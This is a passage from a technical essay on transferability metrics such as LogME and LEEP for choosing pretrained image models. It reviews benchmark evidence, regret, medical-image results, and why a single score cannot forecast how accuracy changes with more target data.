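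The 0.91 figure benefits from hindsight, because the fixed order uses a hierarchy already visible in the benchmark's results. The same order would do worse on a different set of fine-tuning results. It places Inception v3 ninth of 11, but in the LogME paper's experiments Inception v3 was the best model on several datasets.

The critique applies mainly to the benchmark. When one order fits nearly every task, a metric can't score better by adapting its ranking to the task. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that LogME has task-specific signal, though an average of 0.57 doesn't prove that it has none. The result is still bad for the metrics in one respect, because they often misplaced models that sorting by size would have ordered correctly.

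Singh and colleagues found the same pattern outside this benchmark. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on every task in LogME's language experiments. The larger ViT-B came first on eight of 11 tasks in a study of vision transformers, and one version of the YOLO detector came first on four of five in a study of object detection.

### Models of similar quality

People choosing a source model usually have a fixed computing budget, so they don't need a metric to rank ResNet-152 above ResNet-34. Singh and colleagues made the benchmark more realistic by removing its four largest ResNets and DenseNets one after another. With the remaining seven models, every metric's weighted tau was below 0.6 on all datasets except textures and pets. Each metric's weighted tau also dropped steeply on at least one dataset when a single model was removed.

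*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) reports an even sharper drop on surgical video, where the task is to recognize which stage of an operation a frame shows. The researchers scored 15 source models on RAMIE, a set of chest surgery recordings with 13 stages, and 12 on AutoLaparo, a set of hysterectomy recordings with seven. Some models had been trained on ordinary photographs and others on surgical or endoscopic video. They divided the frames into subsets, scored the models on each subset, and summarized the scores by their mean, minimum or maximum.

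LogME ranked the full pools very well, with a weighted tau of about 0.83 on both datasets with the mean as the summary. The H-score's tau ranged from −0.20 to 0.37, depending on the dataset and the summary. TransRate's tau was about −0.2 throughout, so it tended to rank better models lower.

They then removed models from the pool:

| Dataset | Models removed | Weighted tau of LogME |
|---|---|---|
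| RAMIE | None | 0.84 |
| RAMIE | Best three | 0.24 |
| RAMIE | Best three and worst three | −0.07 |
| AutoLaparo | None | 0.83 |
| AutoLaparo | Best one | 0.36 |

LogME reportedly separates strong models from weak ones, but ranks models less reliably, or even in reverse order, when their accuracies are within five to seven percentage points of each other.

Some of this decline would happen with any imperfect score. Suppose a score equals a model's fine-tuned accuracy plus a random error with a standard deviation of three points for every model. It would correctly order two models 99% of the time if they were ten points apart, 68% if they were two points apart, and 59% if they were one point apart. Removing the best and worst models leaves mostly pairs that are close in accuracy, so the score orders a smaller share of them correctly.

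Small pools also make the results noisy. If a metric orders seven models at random, plain tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so a single high or low value is weak evidence about the metric. The decline in tau after removing models is more convincing because it is consistent across metrics and datasets. Whatever the cause, these scores are least reliable for choosing among models of nearly equal quality.

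### ImageNet accuracy and nearest neighbours

The fixed order depends on hindsight, but a model's published accuracy on ImageNet is available before anyone looks at the target task. Chaves, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Basics on Predicting Transfer Performance*, used it as a baseline for 13 metrics. They fine-tuned ten architectures on 11 target datasets, trying 75 combinations of settings for each. To reduce the noise of small pools, they combined comparisons from all 11 datasets, so each estimate used 110 results instead of ten, but they compared models only within the same dataset. They then resampled the results 1,000 times to see how much each estimate varied.

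Most of the metrics did worse than ImageNet accuracy. Only NCTI and ETran were competitive with it, and NCTI had the highest weighted tau of the 13 at 0.66. These results are for full fine-tuning. In theory, the metrics should do better when only the head is retrained, but the researchers found no systematic improvement in that case.

They also combined the metrics, using a method they call Back to Bayes. It first rescales the accuracies $m$ and scores $t$ within each dataset so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then fits a line for each metric $s$ and dataset $d$:

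$$m \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_{s,d}+\beta_{s,d}\,t,\ \sigma_{s,d}).$$

Ten models are too few to fit a line reliably, so the method assumes that the lines for one metric are similar across datasets, and that the metrics resemble each other to some extent. For a new dataset, it predicts each model's relative accuracy from each score and averages the predictions. A metric that has been unreliable gets a slope near zero, so its predictions are about the same for every model and barely affect the ranking.

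Adding ImageNet accuracy raised NCTI from 0.66 to 0.70 and the H-score from 0.11 to 0.61. The H-score's gain probably comes almost entirely from ImageNet accuracy. NCTI's gain is smaller, but it suggests that NCTI and ImageNet accuracy contain partly different information. A combination of NCTI, ETran and PACTran reached 0.71 even when fitted on a single dataset, with 30 data points.

The method needs those fine-tuning results first, but the fitted combination can then be applied to new datasets without further fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Transfer Learning* (Chaves, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the earlier paper's four authors, continues this line of work with a study of simple baselines and combined metrics. The journal TMLR gave it a reproducibility certification.

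Another simple baseline does use the target data. In *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025) set aside 20% of the target training images and used frozen features to classify each one by its 200 most similar images among the remaining 80%. The score is the classification accuracy on the held-out images. The method needs no training and, unlike LEEP, doesn't fit and score a predictor on the same examples.

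Sorkhei and colleagues compared this method with 23 metrics in more than 42,000 experiments, covering four source datasets, 12 main target datasets and 11 architectures. It outperformed all 23 on average across changes in image type, task and architecture.

The best published metric depended on how the source and target datasets differed. When both the image type and the task changed, GBC predicted accuracy best, and LogME and the H-score did poorly. In a test on six versions of one dataset, such as photographs and drawings, all with the same 345 categories, LogME and the H-score did best and GBC was among the worst. The number of classes probably explains much of this reversal, because LogME and the H-score both tend to rise with it while accuracy usually falls. Both tests ranked target datasets for a given source, whereas most users need to choose a source model for a given target.

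The same study also separated two things that a user might want to predict. One is the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. The other is the benefit of pretraining, which the researchers define as

$$\text{RTP} = \frac{\text{perf}(P)-\text{perf}(RI)}{\text{perf}(P)},$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model and $RI$ is the same architecture trained from random weights. If they reach 90% and 81%, the benefit is 0.1. The metrics that predicted accuracy well often predicted this benefit badly. In the main test, GBC was the best published metric for accuracy and PACTran for the benefit. On the dataset with 345 categories, simple distances between the source and target images predicted the benefit best, and PACTran's correlation was negative.

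*Which Model To Transfer* (Renggli, 2022) describes training a linear or nearest-neighbour classifier on each model's frozen features and picking the model whose classifier is most accurate. This is usually several orders of magnitude faster than fine-tuning, but the compute required still grows in proportion to the number of candidate models.

### Source models that did not come from ImageNet

The standard benchmark contains only models pretrained on ImageNet. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, built a framework for varying the source dataset, model size and fine-tuning method. They trained the benchmark's 11 architectures on four smaller datasets as well and measured how well the metrics ranked them on up to 11 target datasets. The table gives the average weighted tau for each source dataset.

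| Metric | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 | Caltech256 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETran | 0.562 | 0.143 | 0.245 | 0.425 | 0.326 |
| SFDA | 0.501 | 0.292 | 0.211 | 0.322 | 0.514 |
| LogME | 0.534 | 0.261 | 0.214 | 0.385 | 0.395 |
| Weight-change score | 0.458 | 0.327 | 0.251 | 0.358 | 0.283 |

ETran fell from 0.562 with ImageNet models to 0.143 with CIFAR-100 models, and LogME fell from 0.534 to 0.261. SFDA still performed well only with models trained on flowers. Published results for ImageNet models therefore may not apply to models trained on small or specialized datasets. All the metrics also did worse when the researchers limited the pool to smaller models.

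The last row shows the researchers' own score, which needs no target labels. To compute it, they fine-tune the source model for two epochs, using its own predictions as labels, and measure how far the distribution of the weights has moved. A smaller change gives a higher score.

Kazemi and colleagues present this score as more robust than the others, but their results only partly support that. It had the highest printed average for CIFAR-100 and Caltech101. However, SFDA's individual results with Caltech101 models average about 0.32, not the printed 0.211, so SFDA should rank first there. After that correction, the four metrics average between 0.34 and 0.39 across the five source datasets, and this score has the lowest average.

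The score did best at predicting the results of head retraining, with an average of 0.387 compared with 0.374 for SFDA and 0.316 for LogME. However, those results came from only two epochs of training, so computing the score once takes about as much training as retraining the head once. The score's main advantage is therefore that it needs no labels.

### Medical images

Medical labels are expensive because they take doctors' time, so medical imaging has more to gain from these metrics than most fields. In *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023) tested seven scores on detecting melanoma, classifying breast tissue and classifying brain tumours, and found that none was reliable and consistent across all three. In the 2024 comparison with ImageNet accuracy, every predictor, including ImageNet accuracy itself, did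 worst and varied most on its three medical datasets, except possibly ETran.

The 2023 study measured performance by balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight, while most of the metrics aim to predict plain accuracy. This mismatch might have caused the poor results. Claßen and colleagues tested this explanation with seven metrics, eight medical target datasets and, for each target, 12 ResNet-18 source models that differed only in their pretraining dataset. They tuned and ranked each model once by accuracy and once by AUC. The metrics agreed poorly with both rankings on all eight targets, even when computed on the full training set that the models learned from. Claßen and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in medical images, not in the performance measure.

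Their own results allow for another explanation, that the reference rankings are too unreliable for any metric to match consistently. On the blood cell dataset, every source model reached an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999, so the reference ranking depends on differences of one or two thousandths. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.64 percentage points. On that dataset, the model pretrained on colon tissue tied with at least three others for second place by accuracy but ranked 11th of 12 by AUROC. Another model ranked third, sixth or tenth by AUROC, depending on which sample of the breast images the researchers used for fine-tuning.

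The choice of source model also matters less when the candidates are this close. The ImageNet model had the best or tied-for-best AUROC on four of the eight targets, and always choosing it would have lost an average of 0.7 points compared with choosing the best model for each target. The largest loss was 3.7 points, on the breast ultrasound dataset. A metric would have to do better than always choosing the ImageNet model to be worth using here.

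### Score gaps and accuracy gaps

For a user to judge whether a higher-scoring model is worth its extra cost, a large difference in scores should mean a large difference in accuracy. Singh and colleagues state the condition for any four models $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$:

$$\text{Acc}(A)-\text{Acc}(B) > \text{Acc}(C)-\text{Acc}(D) \implies T(A)-T(B) > T(C)-T(D),$$

where $T$ is the score. They tested it by computing the Pearson correlation between the differences in score and the differences in accuracy over all pairs of models, and found weak correlations for nearly all the metrics. The pets dataset, where the same LogME difference could mean very different accuracy gaps, is one example.

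If each pair of models is counted in both directions, this correlation equals the Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies, which Nguyen and colleagues used for LEEP. Pearson correlation is a poor test of whether the scores put the models in the right order, but it is useful here because order alone doesn't show how much accuracy depends on the choice of model.

The relationship between score and accuracy is stronger for some metrics and datasets than for others. LogME's scores tracked accuracy among the top models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a food dataset. N-LEEP's scores were roughly linear in accuracy on those three and on a pets dataset, but on an aircraft dataset, higher scores went with lower accuracy. SFDA's scores had a fairly linear relationship with accuracy on most datasets, while those of GBC and TransRate had no useful relationship with it. A user can't tell in advance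 which of these cases a new dataset will resemble.

### Regret

Simple regret, the accuracy lost by using the top-ranked model instead of the best one, avoids the problem of interpreting scores. A mostly correct ranking can still have a large regret. Suppose five models have accuracies of 95, 80, 79, 78 and 77%. One metric swaps the top two and orders the rest correctly. Its tau is 0.8 and its weighted tau is 0.67, but its regret is 15 points. Another metric puts the best model first and reverses the other four. Its tau is −0.2 and its weighted tau is 0.16, but its regret is 0.

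Kwon and colleagues tested how often this happens with 43 models that link images and text, on 22 classification tasks, without fine-tuning the models. The selection methods could use each task's written description, the names of its classes, and the models' accuracy on other tasks.

A given regret matters more when the models' accuracies are close together, so the study also divides regret by the range of accuracies on the task. Because one very poor model could make that range misleadingly wide, the study measures it from the highest accuracy down to the lowest that isn't an outlier by the usual box-plot rule. Suppose nine models have accuracies of 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 78, 76 and 20%, and a method picks the one at 86%. Its regret is four points, or 6% of the full 70-point range, which makes the choice look excellent. Excluding the outlier at 20% reduces the range to 14 points and raises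 the normalized regret to 29%.

| Selection method | Mean regret (points) | Mean normalized regret |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 | 24.7% |
| Average rank on other tasks | 7.35 | 25.7% |
| ModelGPT | 7.11 | 24.3% |
| SWAB | 7.39 | 25.8% |
| Lowest average regret on other tasks | 5.83 | 22.6% |
| The same, with similar tasks counting more | 4.66 | 17.8% |
| Best single model for all tasks, chosen in hindsight | 5.52 | 21.6% |

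ModelGPT and SWAB, two earlier methods that learn to predict rankings, both lost more accuracy than a single model used for every task. This resembles the result of the fixed order on the standard benchmark. They also lost more than picking the model with the highest average accuracy on other tasks, which requires no hindsight or training. Only the study's own method, which gives more weight to tasks with similar images, labels and level of detail, beat the single model.

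The researchers then compared the methods in pairs on every task to check whether the one with the better ranking also picked the better model. When they judged rankings by top-five recall, the share of the five best models that a method places in its own top five, the method with the better ranking failed to pick the better model in 25.7% of comparisons. In those cases it lost 3.3 more points on average than the other method. When they used tau computed on the top five, the failure rate was 43.1%, close to chance.

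The 43% figure may not hold for decisions based on LogME, because the study tested neither LEEP nor LogME. A tau restricted to the top five models also depends on very few pairs, so it is noisier than a weighted tau over the whole pool. The study does show that a ranking measure can give a better score to the method that makes the worse choice, so tests of a metric should also report regret.

A metric can also look better when judged by regret, the accuracy lost by choosing its top-ranked model, than when judged by its ranking. In the original tests of LogME and N-LEEP, choosing the top-ranked model lost little accuracy even when it was not the best one.

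### What the scores are good for

These tests support using a transferability metric to remove weak candidates from a pool, and then fine-tuning the few that remain. Fine-tuning three of ten candidates, with a full search over the settings for each, takes about 30% of the work of testing all ten. The final choice then depends on measured accuracy, so the metric only has to place one good model in the top three. It doesn't have to order those three correctly, which is the task where the scores are weakest.

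Shortlisting works best when the candidates are similar in size and in the compute they need to run, but differ considerably in how well they suit the task. If their sizes differ, size alone may predict the order. The models in the surgical video pools differed considerably in suitability, and LogME ranked them well until the researchers removed the extremes. Shortlisting is also safer with a pool of ImageNet models than with models trained on smaller datasets, because most of the evidence comes from ImageNet models.

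Before relying on a metric, it's worth checking whether a simpler rule would do. ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on earlier tasks take almost no computation if the results are already published. The nearest-neighbour test uses the same frozen features as LogME and is easy to interpret, because its score is an accuracy on held-out examples. Singh and colleagues suggest asking whether a transferability metric is needed if one model performs best on nearly every similar task.

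When the metric and a simple baseline disagree about a candidate, it is safest to shortlist that candidate. The combined scores of Chaves, Valle and colleagues suggest that the two can complement each other. Comparing the shortlisted models also requires a large enough test set. With 156 test images and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is nearly three points, so even after full fine-tuning, the test can't reliably distinguish two models that are one point apart.

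## Why can a score not say how performance changes with more data?

A hospital with 500 labelled scans can't determine from LogME scores whether labelling another 2,000 would be worth the radiologists' time. Each score is a single number computed from the scans the hospital already has, but the answer depends on how much performance would improve with the additional scans.

### One number cannot fix a curve

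Suppose two source models have these error rates after fine-tuning on $n$ target examples:

$$\text{error}_A(n) = 0.10 + n^{-0.5}, \qquad \text{error}_B(n) = 0.02 + n^{-0.3}.$$

Model A improves quickly but never gets below 10% error. Model B improves slowly and can eventually reach 2%.

| Target examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.146 |
| 2,000 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
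| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.083 |

The curves cross near 2,000 examples. A metric that ranked the models perfectly at 100 examples would put A first, so someone who chose A and then collected 10,000 examples would have the worse model.

Even the exact error at one data size does not determine the error at another. The curves $0.10 + n^{-0.5}$, $0.15 + 0.5\,n^{-0.5}$ and $2\,n^{-0.5}$ all give an error of 20% at 100 examples, but at 10,000 they give 11%, 15.5% and 2%. Collecting 100 times as much data might therefore remove less than a quarter of the error or nine-tenths of it. A transferability score contains less information than an error rate, since differences between scores track accuracy gaps only weakly even at a single data size.

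A forecast needs the slope of the curve as well as its height. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, describe a classifier with two numbers: its error $e_N$ at $N$ examples, and its data-reliance $\beta_N$, which measures how much the error would change with a different amount of data. For a curve of the form $\alpha + \eta n^{\gamma}$,

$$\beta_N = -2\eta\gamma N^{\gamma}, \qquad \text{error}(dN) \approx e_N + \Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}-1\Big)\beta_N ,$$

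where $d$ is the factor by which the dataset grows. At 2,000 examples, models A and B have the same error, but A has a data-reliance of 0.022 and B has 0.061. The approximation predicts that four times as much data would cut A's error by 1.1 percentage points and B's by 3.1. The true curves fall by 1.1 and 3.5 points. No transferability metric returns anything like the second number.

### What the formulas leave out

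The formulas for LEEP and LogME both include the number of examples $n$, but only as a count of the examples being scored. Changing $n$ from 500 to 2,500 in LogME's formula would not give the score for 2,500 scans, because the misfit and the eigenvalues are computed from sums over the scans, and the hospital doesn't have the other 2,000.

Neither LEEP nor LogME has a variable for the amount of pretraining. Pretraining affects a score only through the weights of the finished source model, so nobody can score a model with twice as much pretraining until someone has trained it. Neither formula has a variable for model size either. LogME's $D$ is the number of features the extractor outputs, which is 2,048 for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

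The scores also don't estimate how well a network would do without pretraining, so they provide no baseline. Claßen and colleagues note that published ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on three abdominal scan datasets slightly outperformed every source model they had fine-tuned on those datasets, although the training set-ups differed. The benefit of pretraining also changes with the amount of target data. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) compares six fall-detection models with and without source training, using three small numbers of target labels and the full target data. The benefit varied with both the model and the number of labels. In at least one case, source training helped, but the model scored lower after training on a few target labels than before seeing any, and a single score can't describe such a drop.

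### Rank tests do not make the values meaningful

Applying any increasing function to the scores leaves Kendall's tau and weighted tau unchanged, so a metric can have a perfect tau even if its values mean nothing on their own. Let $S_m(n)$ be the score of model $m$ on $n$ examples, and let $g_n$ be an increasing function that can differ for each $n$. At every data size, the scores $g_n(S_m(n))$ rank the models exactly as $S_m(n)$ does and so have the same tau. But depending on $g_n$, they could rise with more data, fall, or stay flat. Testing a metric's rankings, even at ten data sizes, would therefore not show that a rising score means rising accuracy.

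LogME's last step, dividing the log evidence by $n$, is an example of such a choice. In the worked example with labels (1, 0, 0, −1), the useful feature has a total log evidence of −4.028. Duplicating every example lowers the total to −7.313 but raises the LogME score from −1.007 to −0.914. A rank test can't show which of these trends is meaningful.

### What the scores do as the dataset grows

Duplicating every target example is a simple way to see how a formula responds to $n$. The copies add no new information, and training on them is much like training for twice as many epochs, so accuracy should barely change.

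LEEP does not change when every example is copied, because each entry of its table is a sum over examples divided by $n$, and copying multiplies both by the same factor. GBC, TransRate and the original H-score also stay the same, because they too depend on averages. The H-score with shrinkage changes slightly, because copying every example once halves the estimated amount of shrinkage. A score should not change when examples are copied, but the lack of change shows that the amount of data has no separate role in the formulas of the unchanged scores.

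Adding new examples does change LEEP, often in the wrong direction. With one labelled example, the table contains only one target label, so every old label translates to it with probability 1. The predictor therefore gives the correct label a probability of 1, and LEEP is $\log 1 = 0$, its highest possible value. The same happens with any number of examples from a single class. The next table uses the four images from LEEP's worked example. Images 1 and 2 belong to class *a*, and images 3 and 4 belong to class *b*.

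| Images used | LEEP |
|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 |
| Images 1 and 3 | −0.375 |
| All four | −0.384 |
| All four, ten copies of each | −0.384 |

A classifier trained on image 1 alone would label everything *a* and be right half the time on balanced data. One trained on all four images should do better, yet the LEEP score is lower for four images than for one. LEEP fits its table and scores it on the same examples, so it overstates the fit most when there are few examples. The effect is likely to be larger with the 1,000 labels of an ImageNet model than with the two in this example. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues showed that the original H-score can be many times as large on small samples as on large ones.

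LogME moves the other way. With $k$ copies of the four examples, the useful feature's score works out as

$$\text{LogME}(k) = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 - \tfrac{4k-1}{8k}\log\tfrac{k}{4k-1} - \tfrac{1}{8k}\log k .$$

| Copies of each example | Rows of data | LogME, useful feature | LogME, useless feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.007 | −1.072 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.914 | −1.072 |
| 10 | 40 | −0.784 | −1.072 |
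| 100 | 400 | −0.735 | −1.072 |
| No limit | No limit | −0.726 | −1.072 |

LogME treats each copy as an independent observation. It uses the data only through $n$, $F^\top F$, $F^\top y$ and $y^\top y$, so a larger real sample with the same averages would produce the same scores as the copies.

The score rises because the fit term grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for flexibility grows only with $\log n$, so the penalty per example approaches zero. The score therefore approaches −0.726, the average log-likelihood of the best linear model on this feature. The rise from −1.007 to −0.726 describes how a linear model on frozen features becomes better determined, not how a network improves when fine-tuning changes those features.

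### Evidence as an average over a learning curve

LogME has a closer connection to learning curves than LEEP does. By the chain rule of probability, the log evidence at fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is a sum of successive predictions:

$$\log p(y\mid F) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, F).$$

The first term is the log probability the model gives the first label before seeing any labels. The second is the log probability it gives the second label after seeing the first, and so on. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) interpret this sum as the area under a training curve, where the model is tested on each new example before learning from it.

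The order of the examples changes the individual terms but not their sum. Averaging each term over all 24 orders of the four examples, with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 3$, gives this learning curve for the useful feature:

| Examples already seen | Average log probability of the next label |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.072 |
| 1 | −1.013 |
| 2 | −0.981 |
| 3 | −0.961 |

The LogME score is the average of the four values, −1.007. The model's predictions were still improving at the fourth example, but the score doesn't show that. A model with values of −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6 would have the same average as one that stayed at −0.9, although only the first would be likely to gain from more data.

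LogME sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using all the labels, including the ones the model is predicting, so these are not strictly out-of-sample predictions. This should matter little with thousands of examples and only two fitted numbers per class.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, criticize the area under the learning curve as a summary on the same grounds. The area treats all data sizes as equally likely and can't distinguish two methods whose curves cross.

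The equal weighting also gives a lot of influence to predictions made with almost no data. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log evidence equals $n$ times the average cross-validation score over all held-out set sizes. An advantage of the evidence is that it tests a model at every training size instead of one, but 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

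In their example, 100 points come from a straight line plus noise. With a very vague prior on the coefficients, the log evidence was −158.8 for a model with no slope and −160.8 for the correct straight-line model, so the wrong model scored higher. The straight-line model scored higher once they left out the terms for the first 10% of the data.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) show in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* how long the early terms can dominate. They generated noisy data from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model with nine frequencies to one with three. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. But the three-frequency model had the higher evidence until there were 297 points, because it had predicted the first points so much better. Between those two sizes, choosing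 by evidence would have picked the model with the worse predictions.

Part of that delay came from a badly chosen prior. When the researchers gave the nine-frequency model a prior that favored smaller weights at higher frequencies, it did well at both small and large data sizes. LogME fits the strength of its prior to the data, which should shorten the delay, but it uses a single $\alpha$ for all weights, so its prior can't vary with frequency.

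Lotfi and colleagues found the same problem with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet did better than ResNet-18 and VGG19 on small training sets and worse on large ones. The correlation between evidence and test performance was positive for small datasets and negative for larger ones. These tests approximated the evidence for whole networks, while LogME computes it exactly for a linear layer, so the size of the effect may differ for LogME. Like Fong and Holmes, Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms of the evidence, and the resulting score correlated positively with test performance at both small and large sizes.

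Researchers still dispute how well evidence selects models. Lyle and colleagues found that a similar sum over training losses predicted the final test accuracy of deep networks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that high evidence comes with theoretical guarantees on new data, and calls the debate "far from concluded". But those guarantees apply to a model trained on the data already available, so they don't predict how the same model would perform if trained on five times as much.

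### Fine-tuning changes what the scores measure

LogME's main limitation is that it scores features as they are before fine-tuning. This matters even more for a forecast, because how much fine-tuning changes the features depends on the amount of target data. More labelled examples usually allow the network to move further from its starting point without overfitting.

*Simple Transferability Estimation for Regression Tasks* (2023) shows that the type of fine-tuning can greatly change how well a score correlates with results. Its tasks involve locating body parts in photographs of animals. On a bird dataset, LogME's correlation with the results was 0.560 with a setting called half fine-tuning and 0.100 with full fine-tuning. None of the eight scores compared had a correlation above 0.13 with full fine-tuning. On a monkey dataset, LogME's correlation fell only from 0.446 to 0.403, so frozen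 features are sometimes almost as informative about a fully fine-tuned network as about a half fine-tuned one.

Using gradients reduces this problem but does not produce a forecast, because a score that includes information about fine-tuning can still be one number for one data size. Juodelyte and colleagues include a gradient-based estimate of adaptability in their score, but they evaluated it in the usual way, using weighted tau to compare its ranking with one reference ranking per target dataset.

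### Do learning curves really cross?

If learning curves never crossed, a ranking made at 500 examples would still hold at 10,000. The hospital could use it to pick the right model, though not to predict how much accuracy the extra scans would add. How often curves cross therefore matters in practice.

The learning curves of classical methods often cross. Viering and Loog describe how Perlich and colleagues compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression better on small samples and decision trees better on large ones. Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, another simple classifier, and found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. These counts may be too low, because curves can cross beyond the largest sample available.

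Viering and Loog also cite two papers suggesting that curves do not cross. They report that the datasets in one may have been too small to reach the crossing point. The other is about deep learning, and they say deep networks may be an exception for reasons nobody yet understands.

Later results suggest that deep networks are not an exception. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification*, trained 14 image networks on 1,800 plant photographs and again on the full set of 90,000. These were the six most accurate networks on the small set:

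| Network | Accuracy, 1,800 images | Accuracy, 90,000 images | Rank at 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 72.9% | 85.7% | 5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 72.0% | 85.3% | 6 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.2% | 87.1% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 86.0% | 4 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 69.0% | 86.1% | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.3% | 86.9% | 2 |

ResNet-152 gained 18.6 points from the extra data and DenseNet-169 gained 12.8. Across all 14 networks, 17 of the 91 pairs changed order, which gives a tau of 0.63 between the two rankings. Measured accuracy on the small set therefore did not fully predict the ranking on the full set, and a transferability score only estimates that kind of accuracy.

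Still, picking DenseNet-169, the winner on the small set, would have lost only 1.4 points, and training the small set's top three on all the data would have found the best network. Some of the swaps could also be noise, since several networks were within a point of each other. The paper gives the size of the full plant dataset as 90,000 images in one place and 45,000 in another, so the exact range of data sizes is uncertain. The paper also compares architectures, and source models that differ only in their pretraining data may behave differently.

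Hoiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network from four starting points and fitted a learning curve to each. The order of the four was the same at every data size, both on CIFAR-100, with 25 to 400 training images per class, and on the object dataset Caltech-101. Supervised ImageNet pretraining was best, followed by self-supervised ImageNet pretraining, supervised pretraining on a dataset of places, and random weights. A correct ranking of these candidates at 25 images per class would therefore also have been correct at 400.

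The stability held over a 16-fold range of data, but it may not extend to larger sizes. The best starting points also had the lowest data-reliance, so they had less to gain from additional examples, and the gap between such curves narrows as the dataset grows. Hoiem and colleagues say that the strong advantage pretraining gives on small training sets may disappear with enough data.

They also found that the error curves of models with similar numbers of parameters can cross. An ensemble of three ResNet-50s had a higher error than a single Wide-ResNet-50 at 400 images per class, but a lower error on small training sets. But making ResNets deeper barely changed their data-reliance when they were fine-tuned, so the curves of shallow and deep networks were nearly parallel.

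These results suggest that the order of the candidates is most likely to hold across data sizes when they share an architecture and one starting point is clearly better. The order is most likely to change when architectures differ and accuracies are close, and transferability metrics also rank least reliably in those cases.

### How rankings shift with the target sample

Claßen and colleagues isolated the effect of the target dataset on both kinds of ranking. They computed seven metrics (H-score, LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME, NCTI, PARC and SFDA) on 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the training images in each of eight medical datasets. Each sample had the same mix of classes as the full set, and each smaller sample was part of the larger ones. They repeated the sampling with five random seeds, then measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with each other and with the ranking from the full data.

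Every metric's rankings varied more on smaller samples. They were least stable on the breast ultrasound dataset, which has 546 training images, so a 5% sample contains only about 27. At that size, LogME ranked the model pretrained on blood cells first in four of the five samples and last in the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last every time. Even LEEP, the steadiest metric on small samples, ranked a model pretrained on abdominal scans first or fifth, depending on the sample. The H-score was the least stable metric overall.

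The researchers fine-tuned the source models on the full training sets and on two different 5% samples, and many models also changed places in the reference rankings, as the blood cell model did on the breast images. A model could move up in the reference ranking while moving down in a metric's ranking.

These shifts could have two causes. The learning curves may cross, so that the best source model for 27 images is not the best for 546. Sampling noise could also reorder models of similar quality, even if their curves never crossed. Two samples at one small size are too few to separate the causes, and the differences in performance were often tiny. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that curves cross. It is much better evidence that a score from a small sample depends heavily on which images are in the sample, which would also affect any trend predicted from such scores.

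### Could someone extrapolate the scores?

A single score can't describe a curve. The hospital could compute a metric on 125, 250 and 500 scans, plot the scores against $n$ and extend the line to 2,500, but this would predict the score on 2,500 scans, not the accuracy. LEEP scores would often fall with more scans while accuracy improved, and LogME scores would level off at the fit of a linear model on frozen features.

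LogME allows a better version of this idea. Let $\mathcal{L}(n)$ be the total log evidence on $n$ examples, before dividing by $n$. Because the total is a sum of successive predictions, the difference

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(500)-\mathcal{L}(250)}{250}$$

is the average log probability that the linear model gives to each new label between the 251st and the 500th example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed. Repeating the calculation at several sizes recovers a genuine learning curve, and extending that curve gives a real forecast. In the four-example case, the differences are the values in the table, which rise from −1.072 to −0.961.

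However, the forecast is for a linear model on frozen features, measured in the log density of a regression on one-hot labels. Retraining the head on 250 scans and measuring its accuracy on the rest gives that curve more directly. This takes little computation once the features exist, and the result is in units the hospital can use. Neither method would show how much fine-tuning gains from the extra scans.

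Learning to convert a score into a fine-tuned accuracy requires fine-tuned accuracies at several data sizes. With those accuracies, the hospital could fit a learning curve directly and would no longer need the score. In principle, someone could learn the conversion from other datasets. Back to Bayes, the method for combining metrics, does something like this for rankings, but its rescaling removes the accuracy level, which a forecast has to predict.

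The same reasoning applies to model size and pretraining. A developer could score models of three sizes and extend the trend to a fourth, larger size, but would again be predicting a score, with no tested link to the larger model's accuracy.

### The missing test

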